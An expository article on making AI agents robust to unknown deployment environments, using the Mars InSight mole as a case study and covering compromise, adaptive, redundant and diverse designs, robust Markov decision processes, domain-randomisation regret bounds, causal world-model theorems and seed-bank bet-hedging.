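# Robustness to Unknown Deployment Environments in the Design of AI Agents

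## The designer's problem and the strategies available

An AI agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Those surroundings are its environment, such as the ground under a rover, the traffic around a driverless car, or the databases and web services that an office assistant uses. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action from what it has observed so far. The policy uses past observations because an agent seldom sees everything at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot have complete live information about a whole city. Its policy has to draw on the history of what the car has done and what its cameras and other sensors have detected.

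Designers usually settle most of an agent's policy before deploying it. The conditions they expect the agent to meet are the nominal environment, and its nominal performance is how well it does there. The deployment environment is the set of conditions in which it actually operates. If the two environments were certain to match, the designer could look for the policy with the highest nominal performance. But they often differ, and a policy that is excellent in one environment can be useless in another. The designer therefore has to decide how much nominal performance, if any, to give up for protection against a mismatch.

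### Why designers do not know the deployment environment

NASA's InSight lander, which reached Mars in November 2018, carried an instrument that illustrates the problem, although it was not an AI agent. It was a 40-centimetre self-hammering spike, nicknamed the mole, built to drag a string of temperature sensors 3 to 5 metres into the soil. The mole relied on friction between its hull and the soil to absorb the recoil from each hammer stroke. *The InSight-HP³ Mole on Mars* (Spohn, Hudson et al., 2021) puts that recoil at 5.4 newtons normally and 6.9 at worst, against an estimated 6 to 9 newtons of friction in loose Martian sand. The margin was thin, but the team had decent grounds for expecting loose sand. Measurements of how the landing site warmed and cooled showed no sign of a crust, and earlier landers had found crusts only a few centimetres thick. The mole met a sticky crust about 20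 centimetres thick. The soil stood away from the hull, the friction disappeared, and the mole bounced in place with its tip less than half a metre down.

More study of the site might have helped, but it could not have closed the gap entirely. Dietterich (2017) argues in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* that an agent must always act on an incomplete model of the world. Nobody can list every precondition or consequence of an action. For example, a car needs fuel and a charged battery to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tail pipe. Even if a complete model were possible, trying to learn one would be a bad idea, because the error of a learned model rises with its complexity and falls only with more training data.

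Software agents also have to cope with surroundings that change after the design is finished. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give migrated databases, new data formats and updated tools as examples in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

Budgets also shape what designers prepare for. The mole's engineers at first tested it in sharp-edged crushed basalt as well as in rounder sands. When the mole struggled in the basalt, they dropped that material from the formal requirements, partly because no data from Mars supported it and partly because they believed they lacked the time and money for a redesign. The finished mole met every requirement, so it passed verification, but validation, which checks whether the requirements are the right ones, turned out to be insufficient.

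### Three kinds of unknown

A random fault is a breakdown in the agent itself, such as a burned-out motor or a flipped bit in a memory chip, and it may happen even when the surroundings are exactly as expected. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is a tool that times out or returns garbage. Rabanser and colleagues measure resistance to such faults separately from resistance to changed surroundings, such as renamed fields or a different date format. This distinction is useful because the remedies differ.

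An unknown value is a quantity that the designer has identified and given a range, without knowing where in that range the true value will fall. Friction is the standard example. Samvelyan describes such environments as having free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Setting these parameters produces one concrete environment for the agent. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing robust agents, classifies the places where values can shift. The physics may differ from the nominal model, the sensor readings or the commands that reach the motors may be altered, and signals may arrive late. The appearance of the scene, the location of the goal and the feedback from which the agent learns may also change.

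An unforeseen condition is one whose kind the designer never listed, so there is no parameter to vary. The designer also cannot estimate how much is missing from the list. Dietterich calls foreseen uncertainties "known unknowns" and unforeseen ones "unknown unknowns". *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) notes that decision researchers have also called the second kind deep, severe, Knightian or radical uncertainty.

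The mole ran into something close to each of the last two. Crust thickness was on the team's list, but with too narrow a range, and in practice a value outside the range is as bad as a factor nobody listed. Air pressure is the clearer example. In test chambers at Martian pressure, a copy of the mole stalled in some of the stickier sands. When engineers raised the pressure while it was hammering, it began to dig again somewhere between 60 and 100 millibars. Earth's atmosphere presses on the mole's back end with about 57 newtons, several times the recoil, so it had been holding the mole down in soils that gave no grip. The formal test for reaching 3 metres took place in Earth air. Pressure made no difference in loose quartz sand, and since the team expected Martian soil to resemble quartz sand, its estimates still suggested that the mole would work.

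### A specialist and four ways to hedge

Suppose a designer is building a survey robot for a site that is probably firm ground but might be soft sand. The scores below are invented and stand for the amount of survey work each design completes.

| Design | Firm ground | Soft sand |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-ground specialist | 10 | 0 |
| Sand specialist | 2 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |
| Adaptive robot, which spends 2 on testing the ground | 8 | 6 |

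A specialist is an agent optimised for one environment. The specialist for the nominal environment (here, firm ground) is the baseline for comparing other designs, since no agent outperforms it if the forecast is right. It scores zero on sand partly because optimisation removed the slack that would have absorbed an error in the designer's model. Dietterich observes that the best solution to an optimisation problem often lies at the very edge of what the constraints allow, which is also where the model is most likely to be wrong.

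The compromise policy is one fixed policy that does acceptably on both grounds without identifying which one it is on. It gains 6 points on sand but loses 4 on firm ground every time, including the many times when the forecast was right. Designers commonly produce such a policy through domain randomisation, which means training it in simulation under many randomly varied conditions. *Phys2Real* (2025), a project on robots that handle objects, makes the common criticism that policies trained this way often fall back on averaged behaviour, which suits no particular object well.

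Protecting against a wider range of conditions requires greater sacrifices. Dietterich warns that a designer who insists on the best guaranteed score, even if every parameter takes its worst value at once, often ends up with a very poor design. The designer can instead cap the total deviation across all the parameters and solve the problem for several sizes of cap, which shows how much performance is lost as protection increases. In hardware, the sacrifice can be extra weight. Spohn and colleagues calculate that a 2-kilogram mole could have cancelled nearly all of its own recoil and so depended little on the soil, but the mission's limit was 1 kilogram.

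A compromise also works less well as conditions move further from those in training. Chen and colleagues compared 14 robust training methods with 6 standard ones in simulation, freezing each policy after training. Both groups' scores fell as conditions shifted further, and the robust group's lead shrank from 10.3 points on a normalised scale under slight shifts to 5.1 under the largest.

Adaptivity is the ability to detect conditions during operation and change behaviour to suit them. In the table, the adaptive robot loses 2 points by testing the ground, then selects the right gear, so it scores 10 − 2 = 8 on firm ground and 8 − 2 = 6 on sand. This is at least as good as the compromise on both grounds, but the table assumes that the test is always right. A robot that misreads sand as firm ground scores 0 − 2 = −2, and one that makes the opposite mistake scores 2 − 2 = 0. If the test is wrong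 with probability *e* on either ground, the average scores become 8 − 8*e* on firm ground and 6 − 8*e* on sand. At one error in four, these averages are 6 and 4, so the compromise is as good on firm ground and better on sand.

Real tests make errors and take time. In one of Dietterich's experiments, a detector trained on two letters of the alphabet had to recognise when it was shown a different letter. Keeping missed novelties below 5 percent meant wrongly rejecting half of the familiar letters. Waiting for more data makes detection easier, but the agent acts on the wrong assumption in the meantime. How much that matters depends on the job. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a drone controller that adjusts to unfamiliar wind or payloads within 5 seconds of training, which is quick by most standards, but a drone near a wall could crash in that time. An agent does not always need a separate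 sensing stage. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes walking robots that infer the current physics from their own recent movements as they walk.

The mole's operators on Earth also tried to adapt, but they had little information. The depth gauge would engage only once the tip was about 54 centimetres down, and the tip never got there. After the first 3,881 strokes failed to reach the target depth, the team guessed that the mole had hit a stone or some gravel and ordered another five hours of hammering. Spohn and colleagues think the thousands of strokes in one spot may have packed the sand beneath the tip and made it harder to penetrate, in which case acting on the wrong guess made the mole's environment worse.

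Compromise and adaptivity both concern a single robot. The other two hedges, redundancy and diversity, involve having more than one of something, and people often confuse them. Redundancy means having several components that can do the same job, so that one can fail without the system failing. Diversity means that the components differ. The confusion arises partly because definitions of redundancy vary. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2014), an entry in a standard engineering dictionary, covers spare elements whether "identical or diverse", while SEBoK's *Physical redundancy (glossary)* (2025), from a systems-engineering reference work, requires the parallel parts to be independent and identical. Electropedia's *diversity* (2014), a separate entry, says that components are made different to defend against common-mode failure ("common cause failure" in the entry), where several redundant components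 fail at once from one shared cause.

Suppose each survey robot has an independent 1-in-10 chance of a broken motor, and the mission's score is that of the better working robot. A single firm-ground specialist averages 9 on firm ground. Two identical ones average 9.9, because both motors break only once in a hundred missions, but on sand they score 0, as a single one would. Replacing one of the two with a sand specialist lowers the firm-ground average to about 9.2, because the sand robot performs poorly there when the other breaks down, but raises the sand average from 0 to 7.2. Both pairs require hardware for two robots, and the mixed pair also requires a second design.

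A second mole of the same design would have bounced in the same crust, since copies protect against random faults but not against a condition that defeats the design they share.

Diversity protects only where the components differ. If both survey robots use the same battery and it fails in the cold, having different wheels doesn't help. There must also be a way to tell which component got the job right. Dietterich's example of a favourable case is SATzilla, a program for logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of constraints. SATzilla tries solvers that work in different ways, and one success is enough because a program can check a proposed solution, whereas no such check is available when image classifiers disagree about a photograph.

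None of the four hedges guarantees anything against an unforeseen condition. If the survey site were a thin crust over a void, the table would have no column for it, and the adaptive robot's test could still only return "firm" or "sandy". Dietterich met this problem with a vision system that sorted stream insects into 54 groups and would have labelled any leaf or twig in the sample as one of them. When the team let the system decline to answer if its confidence was low, it still rejected about 20 percent of the known insects and accepted about 20 percent of the objects from outside the 54 groups. A varied set of robots might include one that happens to cope with the crust. That is probably the best argument for diversity as a protection against surprises, but it relies on luck, and nobody can calculate that chance in advance.

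### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about these strategies comes from proofs, experiments and field records, which fail in different ways. The arithmetic above is a simple proof that, given those scores and a perfect test, the adaptive robot never does worse than the compromise. No experiment could overturn this, but the result depends on its assumptions. On sand, even a small error rate in the test makes the adaptive robot do worse than the compromise.

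Experiments let a designer measure an agent's robustness instead of assuming it, but only against the changes the experimenter thought to include. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the 15 language models they tested scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed. They caution that these changes are only a subset of the shifts agents face in practice, so the high scores may partly reflect mild tests. For untested shifts, a designer can't rely on what a training method is meant to do, because Chen and colleagues found that the kind of shift a method claims to target did not reliably predict where it performed best.

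Field records contain the real surprises, including ones that no tester would have invented, but they lack a control group. Nobody sent a 2-kilogram mole into the same crust, so the case for the heavier design rests on calculation. The number of trials is also often tiny. For such cases, Spohn and colleagues use a rule from Laplace, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* successes in *n* trials. After a single trial, the estimate is two-thirds if it succeeded and one-third if it failed.

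## Theory: choosing one agent for many possible environments

No robot in the survey example has the highest score on both firm ground and soft sand, so the designer needs a rule for comparing whole rows of the table. Most mathematical work on robust agents uses one of three rules: choose the robot with the highest average score, the highest worst-case score or the smallest maximum regret. These rules can lead to different choices of robot.

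### Average, worst case and regret

Write score(π, m) for how well policy π does in environment m, p(m) for the probability that the designer gives to m, and best(m) for the highest score that any available policy achieves there. The regret of π in m is best(m) − score(π, m). The designer can then look for

- the highest average: max over π of Σ p(m) · score(π, m)
- the highest worst case: max over π of [min over m of score(π, m)]
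- the smallest maximum regret: min over π of [max over m of (best(m) − score(π, m))]

For the survey robots, the best score is 10 on firm ground and 8 on sand. If *p* is the probability of firm ground, the rules give these figures:

| Design | Average | Worst case | Regret on firm ground | Regret on sand | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-ground specialist | 10*p* | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
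| Sand specialist | 8 − 6*p* | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Adaptive robot | 6 + 2*p* | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The adaptive robot has the highest average when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75. Outside that range a specialist does, so a designer who is 80 percent sure of firm ground should build the firm-ground specialist and accept a 20 percent chance of scoring zero. The compromise would have the highest average only if the adaptive robot were unavailable and *p* were between one-third and 0.6.

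The average is only as accurate as *p*, and designers often have little evidence for choosing *p*. Before InSight, for example, only a handful of spacecraft had examined Martian soil, so there was little evidence for estimating the probability of a thick crust. A plain average also assumes that gains add up, so a different average is needed when they compound, as in a growing population.

The worst-case rule needs only a list of environments, without probabilities. It ranks the compromise and the adaptive robot equally because both score 6 at worst, even though the adaptive robot does better on firm ground and no worse on sand. The rule becomes useless if the designer adds an environment where every robot scores 0, such as a thin crust over a void, because all four designs then tie with a worst case of 0. Adding the void doesn't change any design's maximum regret, because the best possible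 score there is also 0.

Regret is odd in a different way, because a robot's regret depends on which other robots are available. Suppose someone invents a robot that scores 20 on firm ground and 0 on sand. The compromise's maximum regret rises from 4 to 14 and the adaptive robot's from 2 to 12, while the old firm-ground specialist's rises only from 8 to 10. The old specialist now ranks above the other two, although none of the three has changed.

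The choice of rule also determines how accurate the ground test must be. With a test that is right with probability *q*, the adaptive robot averages 8*q* on firm ground and 8*q* − 2 on sand, as worked out earlier. If both grounds are equally likely, its average is 8*q* − 1, which beats the compromise's 6 only when *q* exceeds 0.875. Its regret is 10 − 8*q* on both grounds, which is below the compromise's maximum of 4 when *q* exceeds 0.75. Its worst case never beats the compromise's, since 8*q* − 2 reaches 6 only with a perfect test. A test that is right 80% of the time is therefore accurate enough for a designer who minimises regret, but not for one who maximises the average or the worst case.

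Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2013) note in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that most robust planning methods have nevertheless optimized for the worst case, and they use regret instead.

### Planning for the worst case over many steps

The table treats a deployment as a single choice, but an agent usually makes thousands, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s′*. The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the state that comes next:

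V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, point out that the best policy is very sensitive to the probabilities *P*, which designers often estimate badly. Their remedy, which Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked out at about the same time, is to replace each single estimate with a set 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of probabilities that the designer considers possible. The result is a robust Markov decision process, and its Bellman equation has one extra step:

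V(s) = max over a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ) ]

For each action, the calculation finds the least favourable probabilities in the set. It then selects the action that does best under those.

A wider set of possible environments makes the policy more cautious. Suppose a rover can cross a soft slope, which earns 10 if it gets over and 0 if it gets stuck, or take a detour that always earns 7. The designer's best estimate of the chance of getting over is 0.9, which makes the slope worth 9 on average. If the true chance could be as low as 0.8, the slope is worth 8 at worst and the rover still crosses. If it could be as low as 0.6, the slope is worth 6 at worst and the rover takes the detour. If the true chance is in fact 0.9, the rover then earns 2 points less per trip, on average, than it would by crossing.

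Designers can use data to decide how wide the set should be. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* derives the set from a record of past operation, so that it contains the true values with a probability the designer chooses, and then finds the policy with the best worst case inside it. If the rover succeeds in 9 of 10 trial crossings, the best estimate of its success probability is 0.9, but a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.98, so the rover should take the detour. With 90 successes in 100, the best estimate is still 0.9, but the interval narrows to about 0.83 to 0.94 and the rover should cross.

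The extra step adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe the sets with a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and they show that their algorithm has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman calculation. This requires assuming that the least favourable probabilities at one state and action do not restrict those at another, a condition Iyengar calls rectangularity.

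That assumption can exaggerate the danger. Suppose a rover faces two slopes in a row and one of two kinds of sand. One kind gives it a 0.6 chance of crossing the first slope and a 0.9 chance of crossing the second, and the other kind reverses the figures. The rover's chance of crossing both is 0.54 on either sand. A rectangular calculation combines the worse figure for each slope and gets 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which neither kind of sand could produce. If crossing both slopes earns 10 points and a detour earns 5, a rover using this calculation would take the detour, even though crossing has the higher expected score on either sand.

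Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let designers choose how cautious a plan should be, using a precise version of the cap on total deviation that Dietterich describes. The "price" is the nominal performance that a designer gives up so that the plan still works when the data change. Suppose a rover's route has 100 legs, and each uses 1 unit of battery, give or take 0.2. Protecting against the worst case on every leg takes a reserve of 20 units. Bertsimas and Sim let the designer choose a number Γ and protect against the worst case on any Γ of the *n* legs. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the chance of running out is at most exp(−Γ²/(2*n*)). Setting Γ to 30 takes a reserve of 6 units and keeps that chance to at most about 1.1 percent. The adjusted problem is still linear, so computers can solve it quickly even when it is large.

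The saving depends on the errors being independent, and a shared cause undoes it just as it undoes the protection of redundancy. If a cold day raised consumption on all 100 legs, the rover would need the full 20 units, and one carrying 6 would stop on the way.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a result that people often cite against the hope of avoiding these choices with a policy that does well everywhere. The result covers algorithms that search a finite set of points for a good one, testing one point at a time without repeats. If every possible assignment of scores to points has equal weight, any two such algorithms get the same results on average after any given number of tests.

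Suppose a rover is looking for water at three sites in a row, A, B and C. Each may be wet or dry, so there are eight possible maps. If the rover drills at A and finds water, four maps remain. B and C are each wet in two of them, so the discovery at A doesn't help the rover choose where to drill next, and no drilling rule outperforms another.

The theorem does not imply that all agents are equally good in practice, because real environments are not drawn evenly from all conceivable ones. Water, for example, tends to occur in patches. If neighbouring sites match 80 percent of the time and the rover finds water at A, the chance of water is 0.8 at B and 0.68 at C, so it should drill at B. The equality also holds only across the whole collection of problems, so two algorithms can differ on a particular problem. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm may beat another by a wide margin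 on some problem without ever losing to it by as much.

The theorem does rule out robustness without assumptions. Adaptivity in particular needs them, since a ground test is worth its 2 points only if the ground ahead tends to resemble the ground under the wheels. Without such regularities, an agent could observe indefinitely and learn nothing useful.

### Why an unsure agent should use its history

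An agent may see everything around it and still not know which environment it is in, because a property such as friction does not show up in a camera image. The full state then consists of the visible situation and the identity of the environment, which stays fixed and hidden. Because part of the state is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL Is Difficult*, showed that this happens even when nothing is hidden during training. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part is what the agent could not learn from its limited training. In one of their examples, an agent guesses the label of a picture, receives a penalty for each wrong guess and keeps going until it is right. It sees the training pictures so often that it learns their labels and doesn't need to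 remember its earlier guesses. Suppose it then sees a new picture and gives 60 percent probability to "coat" and 40 percent to "shirt". If it looks only at the picture, it answers "coat" every time, and four times in ten it never finishes. If it also remembers its last guess, it switches to "shirt" after one failure and needs 1.4 guesses on average.

The same reasoning applies to the survey robot. Suppose the wheels slip on 10 percent of moves on firm ground and 60 percent on sand, and the robot initially considers the two equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each environment by the probability of the latest observation in that environment, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After one slip, the probability of sand is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.86. After two in a row it is about 0.97, but a robot that considered only its present position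 would ignore this evidence.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that a single known Markov decision process has a best policy that needs only the current state, whereas the best policy for an environment drawn at random from several generally depends on the history. Training across varied simulators can therefore produce an adaptive agent if the policy has memory, but only a compromise between the environments if it does not.

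Finding the best history-dependent policy is hard because the agent has to weigh each action's reward against the information it reveals. Standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on the best achievable average having a particular shape. In the survey example, this average is the largest of 8 − 6*p*, 6 + 2*p* and 10*p*, so its graph against *p* consists of straight pieces and bends upward at each join. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, proved that the average keeps this kind of shape when the environment has undergone an unknown change. The agent has to keep a joint belief about its current state and the change, because each observation depends on both.

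Even unlimited observation may not reveal exactly what changed. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a previously fair coin that now lands heads three times in four. Someone could have produced this same result by turning half the tails into heads, or by turning every tail into a head and half the original heads into tails.

### How far training on random simulators carries over

Domain randomisation aims to maximise average performance across simulated environments, but the agent will operate in only one real environment. Chen and colleagues studied how large the agent's regret can be there. They assume that the designer has *M* simulators and samples them with equal probability, that the real environment matches one of them, and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average performance.

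Their central argument starts from a policy whose regret is at most *C* in every simulator, so its average regret is also at most *C*. The policy with the highest average score has the lowest average regret, so its average regret is at most *C* too. Its total regret across all *M* simulators is therefore at most *MC*, and because regret is never negative, its regret in any one simulator is also at most *MC*. Maximising the average score therefore also limits the maximum regret, though *M* times more loosely.

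It remains to show that a policy with a small *C* exists. If every pair of simulators behaves differently in at least one situation, a policy can visit those situations, eliminate the simulators that don't fit and then act as the right specialist. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for this case that grows only with powers of the logarithm of *H*, the number of steps in the deployment. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened this bound. If some simulators are too alike to tell apart, the bound is a constant times *D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)), where *D* is the most steps, on average, that the agent needs to get from any state to any other by the best route. Ignoring the logarithm, the bound on regret per step is a tenth as large for a deployment that lasts 100 times as long.

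These limits are informative only over long runs. If each step is worth at most one point, no policy can lose more than *H* points, so the square-root limit adds no information until it falls below *H*. If the unspecified constant is 1, with 10 simulators and *D* = 10, this takes about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours for a robot that acts 50 times a second. With 100 simulators, it takes about 20 months. The theorem therefore shows that domain randomisation can work in principle, but not that it will work within a robot's first hour.

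Part of the regret is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any history-dependent policy, there is a set of *M* environments in which its regret is at least of order √(*DMH*). The agent loses reward while it finds out which environment it is in, and better training cannot remove this loss. The survey robot's 2-point test fee is a simple example of this loss.

The limits also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, regret can grow in proportion to *H*. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors, and behind one of them is a pit from which it can't climb out. The pit is on the left in one environment and on the right in the other, and nothing outside the doors shows which. Memory doesn't help, because the robot gets only one attempt. Whatever it does, its chance of falling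 in is at least one-half in one of the two environments, so it can expect to lose at least half of the reward it could have earned there.

In practice, simulators usually vary continuous quantities such as friction, so the number of possible environments is infinite. The limit then involves dividing by the probability that a randomly drawn environment is close to the real one, so an overly wide range weakens the guarantee. For example, doubling the range of each of ten independent parameters makes such a draw 1,024 times less likely and weakens the guarantee by the same factor.

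Fickinger and colleagues study how to recover some of this by fitting the distribution of simulators to recordings from the real system before training begins. They prove that the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters as the data grow, provided the recordings include situations where those parameters matter. If the recordings only show a robot driving in straight lines, for example, the method can't distinguish between two values of a parameter that matters only in turns. By the same averaging argument as before, a distribution that puts half its weight on the true simulator limits regret to 2*C* instead of *MC*.

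These results depend on two further conditions that most robots do not meet. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) observes that the known limits all require at least a finite set of actions, whereas a motor command can usually take any value in a range. The theory also assumes that training finds the best policy. In experiments with real training algorithms, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that performance in changed environments did not rise steadily as training covered a wider range of environments, and that covering the test conditions did not ensure better results. A wider range also makes the learning problem harder, a difficulty the theory leaves out by assuming perfect optimisation.

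### When the true environment is not on the list

These guarantees all assume that the true environment is among those the designer considered. A robust Markov decision process protects against the worst case in its set of environments. A history-dependent agent learns which of its hypotheses is right, but it may still become certain of one when none is right.

The survey robot expects slips on 10 percent of moves on firm ground and 60 percent on sand. Suppose it drives onto a brittle crust where its wheels slip 35 percent of the time. After 100 moves with 35 slips, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of sand. Both hypotheses fit badly, but Bayes' rule only compares them with each other, and sand fits better. Fitting the simulators to data doesn't solve the problem either. Fickinger and colleagues show that if the real system lies outside the simulator family, the fit still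 settles on the distribution that best explains the recordings, which need not produce good behaviour.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of essays in 2020, is one response to this problem. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of such probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the world and leave others open. For example, one hypothesis might be that the wheels slip between 10 and 60 percent of the time, in any pattern. The brittle crust fits this hypothesis even though nobody modelled it. To evaluate a policy, the agent finds the policy's worst expected score within each set and averages these scores across the hypotheses.

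This resembles a robust Markov decision process, except that the agent holds many sets of distributions, of different widths, and can learn which of them to rely on. If the agent applied Bayes' rule to every distribution in a set, the least favourable distribution could change as observations came in, and the agent could abandon halfway through a plan that it had good reason to choose. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by tracking how well the agent would have done in situations that did not arise.

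The reply is only partial, because at least one of the agent's sets must still contain the truth, and even then the agent gets only a worst-case guarantee. A designer can always add a hypothesis under which anything may happen, but that hypothesis gives no more guidance than the void did in the survey example. The mathematics is also at an early stage. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves bounds on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses from a menu of options, which is much simpler than controlling a robot.

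### What a robust agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, concluded that an agent that copes with many changes of environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a diagram of which variables affect which others, together with the probabilities of each effect. Such a model can predict what will happen if someone intervenes, which a record of what usually occurs together cannot do.

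"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent has the lowest possible regret under a large family of changes to its environment, anyone who observes its choices under those changes can reconstruct the causal model of every variable that affects its success. If its regret is merely small, the reconstruction is approximate: the errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy for each change.

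The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose rain may turn firm ground into sand, and the agent must fit firm-ground or sand gear without seeing the ground. The gears earn the same scores as the two specialists. If the ground is sandy after rain with probability *r*, firm-ground gear earns 8 − 16*r* more than sand gear on average. To discover *r*, an experimenter sets up a lottery. With probability *q*, the experimenter makes it rain and lets the ground respond. Otherwise, the experimenter forces the ground to be sand, where firm-ground gear earns 8 less than sand gear. The agent knows *q* but not the outcome. It fits sand gear when *q* is small. If *r* is below one-half, it switches to firm-ground gear as *q* rises past the point where *q*(8 − 16*r*) = 8(1 − *q*).

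If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, then *r* is 0.2. The experimenter can repeat this with dry weather in place of rain. A different result would show that rain affects the ground, and the experimenter would have learned this from the agent's choice of gear alone. The full proof applies the same method to the direct causes of success, then to their causes, and so on until it has covered the whole diagram.

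The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable, including changes that fix, shift or reverse its value, and with any random mixture of such changes. The best policy must also depend on the environment, because if one action is always best, the agent has nothing to learn. Even then, the theorem does not hold for a few finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter its environment, which fits image classifiers but excludes nearly all robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

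The agent in the theorem knows which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that copes without this information could also cope when given it, by ignoring it. Richens and Everitt compare such an agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had the same treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them to relearn the job, so has to know how the treatment acts on their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

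For a designer, the theorem mainly affects the choice of training data. Records of how two variables occur together are generally compatible with either one causing the other, so an agent that has only such records can't have learned the model that wide robustness requires. It needs interventions, data from several environments or an assumption that settles the direction of causation. An agent that has to handle only a few kinds of change can manage with less. The causal information can be recovered from the agent's policy, but the agent may not contain anything that looks like a causal diagram.

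Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result about agents that pursue many goals in a single unchanging environment. In their result, a world model is a table of the probabilities *P* with which each action leads from one state to another. If an agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive steps, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, an observer can estimate each probability from the agent's choices between pairs of goals. The error is at most √(2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))). For a 50-50 transition, with *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, this bound is about 0.11, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The result excludes agents that care only about the next step, because they can behave perfectly without such a model.

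The proof assumes the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. In tests on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as their average performance was good.

The guarantee is weakest for rare events. With the same *n* and δ, the error limit for a transition that happens 1 percent of the time is about 2 percentage points, so an agent could treat the transition as impossible and still meet the standard. This is a serious gap for a designer who worries about surprises, since these are often rare events that matter.

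Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. Suppose wet ground and wheel slip always appear together. An agent can plan for any goal in that environment without knowing whether the water causes the slipping. Once someone drains the site, the agent does need to know this. Success at many tasks in one environment is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cope when the environment changes.

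## Theory: when a population should diversify and when it should sense

The rules in the previous section are for choosing a single agent. A designer who deploys many agents can also make them differ from one another, or give them all a sensor and let them change together. Biologists have studied the same choice in populations of plants and microbes since the 1960s. One strategy is bet-hedging, which *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* defines as making reproductive success less variable while lowering its average.

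The classic case is the seed bank, the stock of living seeds that lie dormant in the soil. If every seed of an annual plant sprouts and the rains fail, the line dies out. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, derived the fraction of seeds that should sprout each year for the population to grow fastest in the long run. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, restate the answer for a simple case. A sprouted seed leaves *Y* new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, a dormant seed survives the year with probability *V*, and good years occur with frequency *p*. The best fraction to sprout is then

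q* = (pY − V) / (Y − V)

or zero if *p* is below *V*/*Y*. When *Y* is very large, this is close to *p*, so the fraction that sprouts should match the frequency of good years.

With *Y* = 4, *V* = 0.9 and good years half the time, about 35 percent of seeds should sprout. The population then doubles in a good year and falls to 58 percent of its size in a bad one, so over many years it grows about 8 percent a year. If all the seeds sprouted, the average yearly growth factor would be 2 instead of 1.29, but the first bad year would kill the whole population.

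### Growth that compounds

The average misleads here because a population's size is the product of its yearly factors, and a single zero wipes out the whole product. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the useful measure is the average logarithm of the multiplication factor, called the long-term growth rate. If environment *e* occurs with probability *p*(*e*) and multiplies the population by *m*(*e*), the rate is

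Λ = Σ p(e) · log₂ m(e)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of growth is a doubling every generation.

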